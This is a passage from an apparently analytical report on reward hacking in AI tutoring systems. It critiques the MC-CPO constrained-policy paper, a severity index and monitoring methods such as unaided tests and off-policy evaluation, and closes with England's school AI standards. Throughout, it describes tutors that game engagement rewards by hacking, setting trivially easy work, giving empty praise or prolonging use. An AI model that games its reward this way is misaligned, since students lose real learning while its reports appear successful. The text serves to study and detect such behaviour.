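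The tutor saved time by setting fewer practice problems. Over the five training levels, it set an average of 4.5 practice problems and showed 7.8 worked examples, compared with 6.0 and 6.4 when activities were chosen at random. The rule required at least one practice problem per level, or five in all, so the tutor set about as few as it could. The average is slightly below five, which suggests that some records were incomplete or the rule did not always hold. The reward led the tutor to favour worked examples, which were quicker, and the rule probably stopped it from setting even fewer problems.

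This is the closest case with real students to a limit restraining a reward that favours less work. However, a worked example can be good teaching, and these students didn't appear to learn less. The experiments can't show that the quota improved learning, because every group had it, including the one with random choices. Testing that would have required a group whose tutor was allowed to show only worked examples.

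A quota avoids one weakness of the demand floor, because a few very hard tasks can't make up for a missing practice problem. The difficulty quota in the Taipei trial worked similarly. Deep Thought's tutor also couldn't replace a problem with an easier one, since it chose only whether students solved the problem or studied its solution. A tutor that wrote its own problems could meet the same quota with trivial ones.

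### Limits on harm to particular students

A limit that works on average can still harm some students, such as beginners who needed more encouragement than the floor allowed. *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) addresses a related problem with RobinHood, an algorithm that learns from existing records and lets designers write their own definition of fairness. One of its tests was a study with real users of a tutoring system. According to UMass, the aim was to improve online tutorials without helping most students at the expense of a protected minority.

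The designer defines a measure of unfairness, $g$, that must not exceed zero, and sets an acceptable risk of error, $\delta$. The algorithm uses part of the data to find a promising policy and the rest to test it. It returns the policy only if a cautious upper estimate of $g$ is zero or less, and otherwise reports that it found no acceptable policy. Metevier and colleagues prove that the chance of returning an unfair policy is at most $\delta$. In the tutoring study and in their tests on loans and criminal records, the fair policies performed about as well as those from other bandit algorithms.

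The same approach could require that struggling students learn no less than they would in ordinary lessons. That would limit the outcome directly instead of the tutor's actions, but it would need a good measure of learning and enough students. With one standard method for such bounds, the margin of error on an average test score between 0 and 1 is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of students. At a 5 per cent risk, the margin is 0.12 with 100 students and 0.04 with 1,000. A small school could therefore rule out only large losses this way, although other methods give narrower margins if their assumptions hold. The guarantee also covers only students like those in the records, and only the outcome that the designer chose to measure.

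## Is it better to train a tutor within limits than to correct it afterwards?

The logic course gave weak evidence that a tutor helps weaker students more if it is trained with its quota built in than if software overrides its forbidden choices. This would make sense, because a tutor trained under a rule can take the rule into account when it plans. Olukola and Rahimi tried to prove this advantage and to demonstrate it in simulation with MC-CPO, an algorithm they published in April 2026. MC-CPO reduced easy work, but their proof contains an error and most of their comparisons were unfair to the alternatives.

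They compare three remedies. A *fixed penalty* subtracts a set amount from the reward whenever the tutor breaks a rule. A *post-hoc filter* leaves training unchanged and blocks or replaces forbidden actions once the tutor is in use. The third remedy trains the tutor within constraints by treating teaching as a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which the tutor maximises its reward while keeping one or more running totals of unwanted behaviour within set limits.

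### How MC-CPO trains a tutor

MC-CPO (mastery-conditioned constrained policy optimisation) enforces the prerequisite rule by masking actions and turns the rules on progress, cognitive demand and coupling into costs.

Masking works on the scores that the tutor's neural network gives to each concept it could teach next. Suppose the scores are 2 for loops over lists, 1 for lists and 0 for variables. The tutor raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the student doesn't know lists well enough to start loops over lists, the mask removes that option, and the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27. A masked concept always has a probability of zero, whatever the network learns, so the tutor can't break the prerequisite rule as long as the mastery estimates are right.

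Olukola and Rahimi also state that the number of open concepts never falls on average if expected mastery never falls, but this doesn't follow. Suppose a concept is open only when a student's estimated mastery of its prerequisite is at least 0.70, and a student at exactly 0.70 is equally likely to move to 0.80 or 0.65. The average estimate rises to 0.725, but the concept closes half the time. The statement would hold if estimates never went down, but in ordinary knowledge tracing a wrong answer can lower them.

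For the other three rules, the tutor solves

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i, \quad i = 2, 3, 4$$

where $J$ is the discounted total of engagement reward, $J_{c_i}$ is the discounted total of cost $i$, and $d_i$ is the budget for that cost. To handle the budgets, MC-CPO uses a *Lagrangian*, a standard way of folding constraints into a single quantity:

$$\mathcal{L} = J(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i \left(J_{c_i}(\pi) - d_i\right)$$

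Each *multiplier* $\lambda_i$ acts as a price for one unit of cost. Training repeats three steps:

1. The tutor teaches a simulated student, choosing only from open concepts, and records the engagement reward and the three costs.
2. It adjusts its policy to increase the reward minus the costs at their current prices.
3. It compares each cost with its budget and updates the price to $\max(0,\ \lambda_i + \beta(J_{c_i} - d_i))$, where $\beta$ is a small step size.

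The penalty for exceeding a limit rises while the tutor is over it and falls towards zero while the tutor is under it. Penalties change more slowly than the tutor's policy, so the tutor has time to respond to them. For small problems with a finite list of states, Olukola and Rahimi argue from standard results that training settles on a policy that stays within the limits and can't be improved by a small change. A very different policy might still be better, and their argument doesn't extend to neural networks.

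MC-CPO also gives newly opened concepts a small extra chance of selection, in case the tutor ignores them. In the 15-concept simulation, this barely changed engagement (32.73 with it and 32.68 without).

### One choice between hacking and progress

In the simplest test, the tutor makes a single choice between "hack", which has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and "progress", which has a reward of 0.6 and a cost of 0. When trained without limits, it learned to choose "hack" 99.9 per cent of the time.

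Under MC-CPO, hacking is worth $1 - \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty for hacking, so progress becomes the better choice once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.4. Suppose the limit on hacking is zero, the penalty starts at zero and the step size is 0.05. While the tutor always hacks, each update raises the penalty by 0.05. The two actions are worth the same after eight updates, and progress is worth more after the ninth. In the experiment, the tutor trained with MC-CPO ended up hacking 0.04 per cent of the time and earning a reward of 0.600, the most a tutor can earn here without breaking the limit.

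Any fixed penalty above 0.4 would also make progress the better choice. Olukola and Rahimi use a penalty of 0.5 for lack of progress, which is the type of penalty that hacking incurs in their proof. This would reduce the value of hacking to 0.5, below the 0.6 for progress. They list a tutor with fixed penalties among the methods for this test but report no result for it.

An adjustable penalty is more useful when the designer doesn't know how large it needs to be. If engagement counted three times as much, as it did in SmartTutor's reward, hacking's reward advantage would grow from 0.4 to 1.2. A fixed penalty of 0.5 would then be too small, but MC-CPO would keep raising its penalty until it was large enough.

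Constraints also help when a rule allows some exceptions. Suppose the tutor may hack in 10 per cent of decisions. The best policy within that budget earns

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.64$$

A fixed penalty can't reliably produce this policy. Below 0.4 the tutor always hacks, above 0.4 it never does, and at exactly 0.4 every rate of hacking gives the same net reward, so the tutor needn't settle at 10 per cent. An adjustable penalty can keep the average near the budget. But a tutor that maximises engagement will hack as often as the budget allows, so designers should expect frequent hacking if they set a generous one.

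*Position* (2025) argues more broadly for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning. It attributes the weaknesses of fixed penalties to their replacing the constrained problem with a different one. Lagrangian methods remain close to penalties, since the fixed coefficients become multipliers that adapt during training. The paper also cites large-scale uses, including fairness across 100 subgroups and safety thresholds for language models. These examples suggest that the method can work on problems much larger than a choice between two actions, though none involves tutoring.

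Olukola and Rahimi give another reason to doubt fixed penalties, a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. The theorem concerns *potential-based shaping*, which gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$ and adds a bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng and colleagues proved that this kind of bonus never changes which policy is best. Suppose progress moves the student from a state with a potential of 0 to one with a potential of 1, and the session ends one step later at a potential of 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the tutor gains 0.99, then loses 1 at the next step, which is also worth 0.99 after discounting. The bonus therefore cancels out, and hacking remains the better choice. Designers use such bonuses to speed up learning when the real reward arrives late. A penalty for hacking doesn't have this form, because the tutor never gets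 the lost reward back, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the penalties in these experiments to fail.

### Can a filter choose progress?

The filtered tutor earned only 0.0005 in the two-action test. Olukola and Rahimi connect this result to their "safety gap" theorem, which states that in some problems any tutor filtered after training earns less than the best tutor trained within the limits.

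Their proof uses a slightly larger example. The tutor can hack for a reward of 1, take a safe action that earns nothing, or choose progress, which earns nothing at first but leads to a step worth $R$, between 0 and 1. Trained without limits, the tutor always hacks. Olukola and Rahimi argue that a filter can't switch it to progress, because the original policy gave progress no probability. The filtered tutor therefore earns 0, while a tutor trained within the limits earns $R$.

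However, the condition they place on filters allows the switch. If $\pi^U$ is the original policy and $\mathcal{F}$ is the filter, the condition is

$$\text{supp}(\mathcal{F}(\pi^U)) \subseteq \text{supp}(\pi^U) \cup \mathcal{A}_f$$

Here "supp" means the set of actions with probability above zero, and $\mathcal{A}_f$ is the set of feasible actions. The filtered tutor may therefore take any action that the original policy sometimes took *or* any feasible action. Because progress is feasible, a filter can replace hacking with progress. The filtered tutor then earns $R$, as much as the best constrained tutor, so the theorem is false as stated.

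Removing $\mathcal{A}_f$ from the condition would not fix it. The original policy never took the safe action either, so a filter that had to avoid hacking would have no actions left to select.

The experiment has a similar problem. It offers only two actions, so a filter that removed hacking and chose the remaining action would always choose progress and earn 0.6. The reported 0.0005 looks like what a filter would earn if it cancelled the hack and put nothing in its place. The original policy chose progress about 0.1 per cent of the time, which would earn $0.001 \times 0.6 = 0.0006$. MC-CPO's large lead over the filter in this test therefore depends on the filter not replacing the hack with another action.

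A different example shows why training within limits can still be better. Suppose a tutor is allowed to open with either a chat about the student's hobbies or a short explanation. After the chat, it can either give empty praise, which earns a reward of 1 but breaks a rule, or wait, which earns nothing. After the explanation, it can set an exercise that earns 0.6.

A tutor trained without the rule opens with the chat, because praise will follow. The filter allows the chat but then blocks the praise, so the tutor gets no reward. A tutor trained under the rule opens with the explanation and gets a reward of 0.6. Replacing each forbidden action with the best permitted one doesn't solve this, because the mistake was opening with the chat, which the rule permits.

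Training within limits therefore matters most when permitted actions are valuable mainly because they lead to forbidden ones. A one-step bandit such as SmartTutor considers only the immediate reward, so it would never open with a chat because that could lead to praise later. If its estimates are accurate for every action, choosing the best permitted action after training gives the same result as training with the rule.

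### Five concepts in a chain

In the five-concept simulation, where the unrestricted tutor hacked 93 per cent of the time, Olukola and Rahimi report a return of 3.54 for MC-CPO and 2.94 for the filtered tutor. MC-CPO earned more only because it still hacked 30 per cent of the time. Without hacking, the most any tutor can earn in this simulation is $0.6 \times 4.901 = 2.94$, because each teaching step earns 0.6 and five steps count as 4.901 after discounting. Olukola and Rahimi instead attribute the difference to filtering and call it a "persistent reward gap".

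MC-CPO's advantage was in learning. One of the reported costs counts the steps that bring engagement but teach nothing. Subtracting this cost from 4.901 gives the number of concepts learned, with later concepts counting slightly less. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the rules of the simulation, for comparison.

| Tutor | Engagement return | Time spent hacking | Concepts learned (discounted) |
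|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 4.77 | 93% | 0.26 |
| Filtered | 2.94 | 0% | 1.27 |
| MC-CPO | 3.54 | 30% | 2.31 |
| Random choice among open concepts | 2.94 | 0% | 2.23 |
| Always the next unlearned concept | 2.94 | 0% | 3.92 |

MC-CPO's simulated students learned 1.8 times as much as the filtered tutor's, but a tutor that picked open concepts at random would have taught nearly as much as MC-CPO without any reward hacking. The filtered tutor seems to have kept returning to concepts the student already knew, which earned the same reward, 0.6, as new ones. A filter could avoid much of this repetition by choosing its replacements at random.

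MC-CPO's results also varied widely between runs. The standard deviation of its hacking rate was 28 percentage points, almost as large as the average rate.

### Fifteen and twenty-five concepts

For a larger test, Olukola and Rahimi gave the tutor a neural network and 15 concepts, with sessions of 100 steps. They trained each tutor ten times, for a million steps each time.

| Discounted total | Unconstrained | MC-CPO | Change |
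|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement reward | 34.64 | 32.73 | −5.5% |
| Progress cost | 0.917 | 0.871 | −5.0% |
| Demand cost | 19.02 | 9.69 | −49.1% |
| Coupling cost | 27.14 | 23.14 | −14.7% |

MC-CPO halved the demand cost while giving up about a twentieth of the engagement reward, which looks like a good trade. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether a filter or a penalty would have done as well, because the tutors using them had exactly the same reported results as the unconstrained one.

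Olukola and Rahimi applied the same mask to the filtered and unconstrained tutors during testing, so they effectively tested one tutor twice.

The penalised tutor lost 0.5 for each unit of progress cost and 1.0 for each unit of coupling cost. It had no penalty for low demand, the cost that MC-CPO reduced most. Olukola and Rahimi describe the penalty as small compared with the engagement reward, but the reported costs imply a penalty of

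$$0.5 \times 0.917 + 1.0 \times 27.14 \approx 27.6$$

which is 80 per cent of the engagement reward. The penalised tutor was left with a total of about 7.0. MC-CPO's policy would have scored about 9.2 under the same formula. The penalised tutor therefore failed to find a policy that its own reward favoured, so the problem was probably in its training or in how the software applied the penalty.

The penalties were also much smaller than MC-CPO's learned multipliers, which were roughly 5 to 9. A fairer comparison would give the other tutor fixed penalties of that size on all three costs. If it then behaved like MC-CPO, the benefit of learning the multipliers would be to save the designer the work of finding the right penalties.

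The budgets are puzzling too. Olukola and Rahimi set them at 1.02 times the unconstrained tutor's costs and counted a budget as met if the tutor exceeded it by up to 10 per cent, so an average unconstrained tutor would easily pass. MC-CPO's costs were all well below these budgets, so its multipliers should have fallen to zero and stopped pushing the costs down.

The budgets as described therefore can't explain why the demand cost halved. One possible explanation is that MC-CPO trained with the mask, whereas the unconstrained tutor had it only during testing. Another is that the paper describes the budgets incorrectly. Training a tutor with the mask but no budgets would help separate these explanations.

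With 25 concepts, MC-CPO reportedly met all the budgets in eight of ten runs, while the other methods met none of them in any run. But the budgets were set above the unconstrained tutor's costs, so that tutor should have met them, which conflicts with the reported result.

Olukola and Rahimi also tested the finished 15-concept tutor by adding random noise, with a standard deviation of up to 0.2, to its mastery estimates. Engagement fell by only about 0.3 per cent, and the tutor still met its budgets in every run. But random errors partly cancel out over a session, whereas easy true-or-false questions push estimates in one direction. A test with errors in one direction would be more relevant to a tutor that can choose its own questions.

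### Limits during training

MC-CPO discourages violations only once the multiplier that sets their penalty has grown, so in the two-action test it often broke the limit at first. This does no harm to simulated students, but a tutor that learned this way in a school would teach its first classes badly.

Joshua Achiam and colleagues addressed this problem in 2017 with *constrained policy optimisation*. At each update, their algorithm searches only policies close to the current one and picks the one with the highest estimated reward among those estimated to stay within the limit. They proved a bound on how far each update can exceed the limit. Small violations remain possible because the algorithm relies on estimates and approximations. Olukola and Rahimi call this method a widely used baseline, but they do not compare MC-CPO with it.

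They distinguish MC-CPO from such methods mainly by its mask, which allows more actions as the student learns. The mask is a sensible way to apply prerequisites, but it doesn't require a new kind of decision process, because standard ones already allow different actions in different states and the student's estimated mastery is part of the state. A designer could therefore add the same mask to Achiam and colleagues' algorithm.

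Olukola and Rahimi also describe two newer approaches that could be useful for tutors. Feasible policy optimisation, from 2025, is based on the idea that requiring full compliance at every update may be too cautious. It widens the range of situations in which the policy is safe as training proceeds. This could speed up training in simulation, where temporary violations hurt nobody. Constraint-conditioned policy optimisation, from 2023, trains a policy that can adapt to different limits after training. A school could use something similar to lower the minimum level of demand on a struggling class without training a new tutor.

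### Runs built from student records

Olukola and Rahimi also built training environments from two collections of student records. One comes from Junyi Academy, an online learning platform in Taiwan. It covers more than 16 million practice attempts by over 72,000 students between August 2018 and July 2019, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Learning Techniques in Educational Data Mining* (2023). The other, XES3G5M, contains more than five million answers that third-grade pupils in China gave to maths questions.

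| Result for MC-CPO | Junyi Academy | XES3G5M |
|---|---|---|
| Mastery gain per episode, compared with the unconstrained tutor | +18.3% | +54.0% |
| Runs that met every budget | 0% | 20% |

MC-CPO never taught any of these students, although Olukola and Rahimi call the evaluation "real-world validation". The records show how students responded to the exercises they received. Predicting their responses to different exercises requires a model, so the mastery gains are estimates from a simulation.

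The budget results are the larger problem for a method designed to keep a tutor within limits. Each budget was 90 per cent of the unconstrained tutor's cost. With the 10 per cent tolerance, a tutor passed if its cost was no more than

$$0.90 \times 1.10 = 0.99$$

times the unconstrained cost. MC-CPO therefore had to cut each cost by only 1 per cent, and it failed in every run on the Junyi data and in four-fifths of the runs on XES3G5M.

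Multipliers rise when a tutor exceeds its budgets, so the positive multipliers in both sets of runs show only that MC-CPO was penalising the costs. Olukola and Rahimi take them as confirmation that the constraints were working, but in most of these runs the tutor was still exceeding its budgets.

The 54.0 per cent gain on XES3G5M may also be unreliable, because the figures for the unconstrained tutor are identical to those from the 15-concept simulation, including its engagement return of 34.64. Two different environments would be very unlikely to produce identical averages. If the figures were copied from the simulation, MC-CPO's result on XES3G5M has no valid baseline. If the two environments were the same, the student records had little influence on the result.

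### Correct answers without a mastery upgrade

Olukola and Rahimi also used the student records to look for interactions in which a student answered correctly but their mastery did not immediately rise. They call this "engagement–learning decoupling" and report a rate of 26.5 per cent for Junyi Academy and 3.1 per cent for XES3G5M. In their view, these rates show that the problem MC-CPO targets is directly observable in deployed tutoring systems.

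However, such answers are a normal part of practice. IEEE DataPort's *Assistment2009* dataset comes from exercises in the ASSISTments tutoring system that normally require three correct answers in a row for mastery. A student who already knows the skill and answers the first three questions correctly gets an upgrade only on the third. The first two answers would count as decoupled, even though they provide part of the evidence needed for the upgrade.

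Other mastery rules have the same effect. *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?* (Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that use the success rate over recent attempts or require a mastery estimate above a threshold, often 0.95. In the earlier knowledge-tracing example, the estimate passed 0.95 only on the third correct answer, so the first two would bring no upgrade, even though each raised the estimate substantially.

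Correct answers after an upgrade may also be useful. Zhang and colleagues studied 543 students using Rori, a maths tutor that works through WhatsApp. Students who finished a lesson with an estimate of at least 0.98 answered 83 per cent of questions correctly in the next lesson, compared with 69 per cent for those who finished between 0.95 and 0.98. The gap fell to about 4 percentage points after the researchers accounted for differences between students and between questions. This is only an association, but it suggests that stopping at 0.95 may sometimes be too early.

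Some of this practice is probably wasted. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which unnecessary repetition made up as much as 58 per cent of practice in unoptimised systems. The decoupling rate combines this waste with useful review and the ordinary practice that leads up to an upgrade. The large difference between 26.5 and 3.1 per cent may reflect how the two collections record mastery as well as how much students learned.

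Olukola and Rahimi also calculated the rates from only about 2 per cent of the Junyi interactions (340,988) and about 4 per cent of those in XES3G5M (199,605). These samples are large enough to make random error small, but the rates may not apply to the full collections unless the samples are representative.

Even an accurate rate wouldn't show that a tutor had learned to exploit its reward, which reward hacking requires. Students working through a fixed worksheet would also give many correct answers without an immediate upgrade, and a worksheet has no reward to exploit.

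## How can drift towards easy work be detected?

A useful check shows changes in what the tutor chooses or in what students can do without it. Olukola and Rahimi combined several signals from SmartTutor's logs into one score that separates the worst simulated tutors from the others. But the score depends on the tutor's own mastery estimates and on how the designer scaled the reward. A school would also need to test students without the tutor's help.

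### The severity index

The Reward Hacking Severity Index (RHSI) of Olukola and Rahimi multiplies how much reward a tutor earns by how often it breaks the rules on progress, demand and coupling:

$$\text{RHSI} = \frac{V}{V^*} \times \sqrt{\frac{v_2^2 + v_3^2 + v_4^2}{3}}$$

Here $V$ is the tutor's average reward per session and $V^*$ is the highest average among the tutors compared. Each of the three $v$ terms is the share of checks the tutor fails for one rule. The index is high only when a tutor gets a high reward and often breaks the rules, which matches the paper's definition of reward hacking.

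The mixture tutor earned 78.0 per session and the engagement tutor 148.8, so the mixture's share of the highest reward was 0.524. Its failure rates combine to 0.606. With limits, the same reward gave a share of 0.433 and a combined failure rate of 0.237. Using unrounded figures, the two scores are

$$0.524 \times 0.606 \approx 0.317 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.433 \times 0.237 \approx 0.102$$

The limits therefore cut the index by about two-thirds. The engagement tutor scored 0.645 and the mastery tutor 0.105.

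Part of that cut is automatic, because the constrained tutor had to meet the demand floor and the index counts failures to meet it. If the index didn't count those failures, the scores would be 0.323 for the mixture, 0.124 for the constrained tutor and 0.093 for the mastery tutor. The limits would still help, but the mastery tutor would then do best.

A tutor can also get a low score by earning little reward. If it failed every check but earned only a fifth of the highest reward, it would score 0.20, below the 0.25 that Olukola and Rahimi mark as a realistic threshold for deployment. This tutor would pass and wouldn't be hacking its reward, but it would be no use to students.

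The share of the highest reward is hard to interpret because each tutor's total comes from a different reward. SmartTutor multiplies mastery gains by 100. Multiplying them by 300 would have raised the mastery tutor's score from 0.105 to 0.314 for the same sessions. Judging every tutor on engagement reward would remove this problem but change the ranking. By the earlier estimate, the mixture tutor collected about 177 points of engagement reward and the engagement tutor 149, so their scores would be 0.61 and 0.54.

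The thresholds matter too. Olukola and Rahimi recalculated the index for 20 combinations of demand floor and window length. These are some of the averages for windows of ten actions:

| Demand floor | Mastery tutor | Tutor with limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.104 | 0.096 |
| 0.40 | 0.117 | 0.097 |
| 0.45 | 0.168 | 0.183 |
| 0.50 | 0.180 | 0.228 |

The engagement tutor had the worst score in all 20 combinations. The mastery tutor beat the constrained tutor in all eight combinations with a floor of 0.45 or more. Olukola and Rahimi write that the constrained tutor won all 12 at lower floors, but their figures show 11. The higher floors are somewhat unfair to the constrained tutor, which was trained to meet a floor of 0.40 and might have chosen differently under a stricter one.

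Olukola and Rahimi say their index runs from 0 to 1, but some sessions must have scored above 1. Across individual sessions, the engagement tutor's scores have a mean of 0.737 and a standard deviation of 0.615, and numbers between 0 and 1 with that mean can't have a standard deviation above about 0.45. The likely cause is that $V^*$ is an average. A session that earned twice the average and failed every check would score 2. The median of 0.435 is a better guide to a typical session, and it is still far above the constrained tutor's 0.091. In *MC-CPO*, Olukola and Rahimi scale violations by the unconstrained tutor's costs instead, so scores from the two papers aren't comparable.

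### Counting the tutor's actions

A designer can count how often the tutor chooses each action from week to week. This takes little work, because the logs already contain the choices, and it would catch a steady rise in encouragement. The designer should also look at single sessions, because the totals would look varied even if one session were all hints, another all worked examples and a third all encouragement.

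The average difficulty can also hide a drift when weaker students leave. Suppose a tutor starts with 50 weaker students, who get exercises of difficulty 1, and 50 stronger ones, who get difficulty 3. The average is 2.0. A month later, half the weaker students have left and the tutor has lowered the difficulty by 0.3 for everyone. The average is now 2.03, although every remaining student is doing easier work.

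*Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the items that students of a given proficiency receive at each step of a course. The researchers applied the method to four sets of logs, the largest with almost three million answers from 100,000 users of Pix, a platform for digital skills. If a system adapts well, stronger students should get harder items, and the level should rise as students progress. The estimate can't separate the software's choices from the students', because some students pick their own exercises.

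Counting each type of action a tutor takes misses changes within a type, because an exercise still counts as an exercise when the tutor has made it trivial. With a language-model tutor, the replies have to be labelled first, which adds cost and errors. A shift towards hints may also be good teaching if the topic has become harder, so it is better treated as a reason to test students than as proof of a fault.

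### Testing students without help

Testing students without help would reveal copied answers and inflated mastery estimates, and waiting a week or more before the test would show what they remember. But tests take lesson time, and someone has to write and mark them. They also exclude students who have already left, and a low score doesn't show which of the tutor's actions caused it.

A measure that is easier to collect is whether the student gets later questions right on the first attempt. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* used it, among other outcomes, in a science practice system from CK-12, a non-profit that provides free school materials. After a wrong answer, the software offered one piece of help, such as a hint, a paragraph from the lesson or the first letter of the answer, and the student tried again. For several months the software chose the help at random,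 which let the researchers compare 43,355 pieces of help. The help that most improved the second try was not always the best for later questions. For instance, seeing the first letter may help a student get the second try right without teaching anything that helps with later questions.

The later outcomes were also much noisier. The researchers wanted to base the reward 40 per cent on success on the second try and 60 per cent on estimated ability over the whole session. Even with a million students, they could not tell which help was best by that standard for many questions, so they used success on the second try instead. In a live comparison covering 166,000 sessions, the resulting system did significantly better than random help. However, the comparison only measured outcomes within the same practice session, so it doesn't show what students remembered later.

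A check based on first attempts should count only those made without a hint, since CK-12's students could ask for one before answering. A tutor that picks the questions could also raise the success rate by picking easy ones. Choosing some questions at random, as the geography site did with every tenth question, prevents this.

### Comparing groups of students

Test scores can fall because the syllabus got harder, or rise because the teacher improved. If, as in the Taipei trial, a random group of students follows a fixed sequence of work while the tutor chooses work for the rest, the difference in scores shows whether the tutor does better than the sequence. This comparison would detect harm even from causes that nobody thought to log. It wouldn't detect faults that the tutor and the sequence share, or explain why the scores differ.

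The main drawback is the number of students required. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, a trial with two equal groups needs about 1,400 students in total. If only a tenth of the students follow the fixed sequence, it needs about 3,900, though adjusting for earlier test scores reduces both figures. *Which Students Benefit from Personalized Learning?* (de Barros and Ganimian, 2021) made a comparison of this kind with 1,528 students from 15 Indian schools. One group could use only the exercises for their grade, and the other got exercises suited to their own level. A single school can't run a trial that large, but a company or a ministry could.

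An average gain can still hide harm to some students. If four-fifths of students gain 0.10 standard deviations and the rest lose 0.20, the average is a gain of 0.04. Olukola and Rahimi cite work by Nie, Reuel and Brunskill (2023) as showing that personalisation by reinforcement learning can harm some groups. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* says that work offers a method for examining how a tutor's decisions and effects vary with students' initial test scores and maths anxiety. But in both studies in *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (Ruan, Nie and colleagues, 2023), the students with the lowest initial scores benefited most from a tutor that teaches volume through a story.

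Opposite effects on different kinds of learner can cancel out when their results are combined. In a Stanford course project, Argento and Wu trained tutors on simulated learners with three different rewards. Compared with a reward for quiz results, a reward learned from a judge's preferences made the tutor cover a wider range of concepts with two kinds of learner and a narrower range with a third. The effect was not significant when all three kinds were combined.

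Subgroup results are much less precise than overall ones. In the Taipei trial, Chung and colleagues estimated that the benefit was 0.145 standard deviations smaller in higher-tier schools ($p = 0.328$). The implied 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.44 smaller to 0.15 larger, so a substantial difference remains possible. With two groups of equal size, it takes four times as many students to estimate the difference between their effects as precisely as the overall effect. Checking many groups also produces false alarms, with a 40 per cent chance of at least one in ten independent checks at the 5 per cent level, so it makes sense to choose a few important groups in advance.

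### Predicting a new tutor's effect from old logs

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would perform from records of an older one. It could catch a bad tutor before any student meets it. Importance sampling, the method behind the Refraction estimates, gives each old session the weight

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

so sessions count more when the new tutor would have been likelier to make the same choices. Suppose the old tutor chose at random between two actions and the new one has a definite choice at every step. After ten steps, only one session in 1,024 matches, and it counts 1,024 times. After 150 steps there will be no matching sessions at all.

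Using importance sampling to compare policies from logged sessions can bias the comparison towards quick rewards. *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* (Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill) shows this with a chain of ten states. Going left earns 1 and returns to the start. Going right earns nothing until the last state, where each further step earns 10. Going right is far better over 200 steps, but random choices rarely get that far, so the logs contain few of the large rewards. With 1,000 logged sessions, the policy that goes left scored higher under importance sampling about 60 per cent of the time. Under a less noisy version, which divides by the total of the weights, it scored higher about 95 per cent of the time.

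A tutor's logs could have the same gap. If the old tutor seldom set enough exercises in a row for their benefits to appear, encouragement will look better than it is, and the check will favour the behaviour it was meant to detect.

Doroudi and colleagues also show that importance sampling can favour policies that do well only in short sessions. In their example, sessions last 2 or 80 steps. One policy earns about 1.4 on average and the other about 40, but their typical estimates are 0.98 and 0.01, so the worse policy typically gets the higher estimate. The researchers warn that this matters for educational games, where a bad policy may drive students away early.

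The CK-12 system avoided most of these problems. It evaluated one choice of help at a time, its logs came from random choices, and each piece of help in the analysis had at least 100 observations. Those conditions make off-policy evaluation much more trustworthy than it is for a tutor that plans a whole course.

Another approach is to fit a student model to the logs and test the new tutor on it, but the result depends on the model. In *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017), Doroudi and colleagues propose testing a policy on several student models to see whether its advantage holds under different assumptions. *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning* likewise altered the simulated learners after training. The learned policy's performance fell most when the learners were weaker than those in the data.

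The estimates can be worst when a tutor has moved away from past practice. In another Stanford course project, Bora trained a tutor with an algorithm meant to be cautious about unfamiliar actions. The tutor changed only about 11 per cent of its choices, yet its estimated value rose by 60 per cent. Bora attributes the rise to overestimation, partly because it grew as the policy became less random. If the new tutor has actions that the old one lacked, such as newly written hints, most methods have no past data on those actions to use. *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (2024) describes this problem and notes that a short trial may not help, because year-end assessments come too late.

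Even an accurate estimate is of little use if the logged outcome is a poor measure of learning. In all five academic years it studied, *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (2023) found only weak correlations between a tutor's logged rewards and the improvement in students' exam grades from before the tutoring to after it. The records in *HOPE* (2023) also include the learning gain between a first and a final test, for 1,307 students over seven semesters. Students had to take both tests before the logs could be used to estimate learning gains.

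### What official standards ask of school products

England's standards for generative AI in schools address several of these problems. Under the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), updated in January, products should begin with hints or partial steps and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. They should record when students hand their thinking over to the software, and report to teachers how often students ask it to think for them and how much of their thinking it does. They should also have time limits and report how long each student spends using the product.

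The department says that products should not keep asking questions without a clear teaching purpose, or change their responses when a student tries to end a conversation. It counts using flattery or guilt, and designing interactions "to prolong use, for increased engagement or revenue", as manipulation or exploitation.

These rules would more readily detect a chatbot that gives answers or delays goodbyes than one that sets easy work. A tutor could give mostly hints and simple questions and still comply, since the department wants help to start with hints. The standards discourage complete worked examples by default. This would restrict some of what SmartTutor's mixture tutor did, but it would also restrict a teaching method that can work well. The standards apply to generative AI, so software that only selects from ready-made exercises appears to fall outside them.

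The department wants "robust and transparent evidence" for suppliers' claims, and a published plan with outcome measures for child development. It doesn't specify an unaided test, a comparison group or a minimum gain in learning.

The standards are guidance and carry no penalties of their own. Bailey (2026), in *Schools*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, says they set clear expectations. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspects that many tools schools use or are considering do not yet meet the new sections. The department also lists laws that do bind suppliers or schools, including the Online Safety Act, the UK's data protection law and the Equality Act. These laws cover harmful content, personal data and discrimination, but none requires evidence that students learn.

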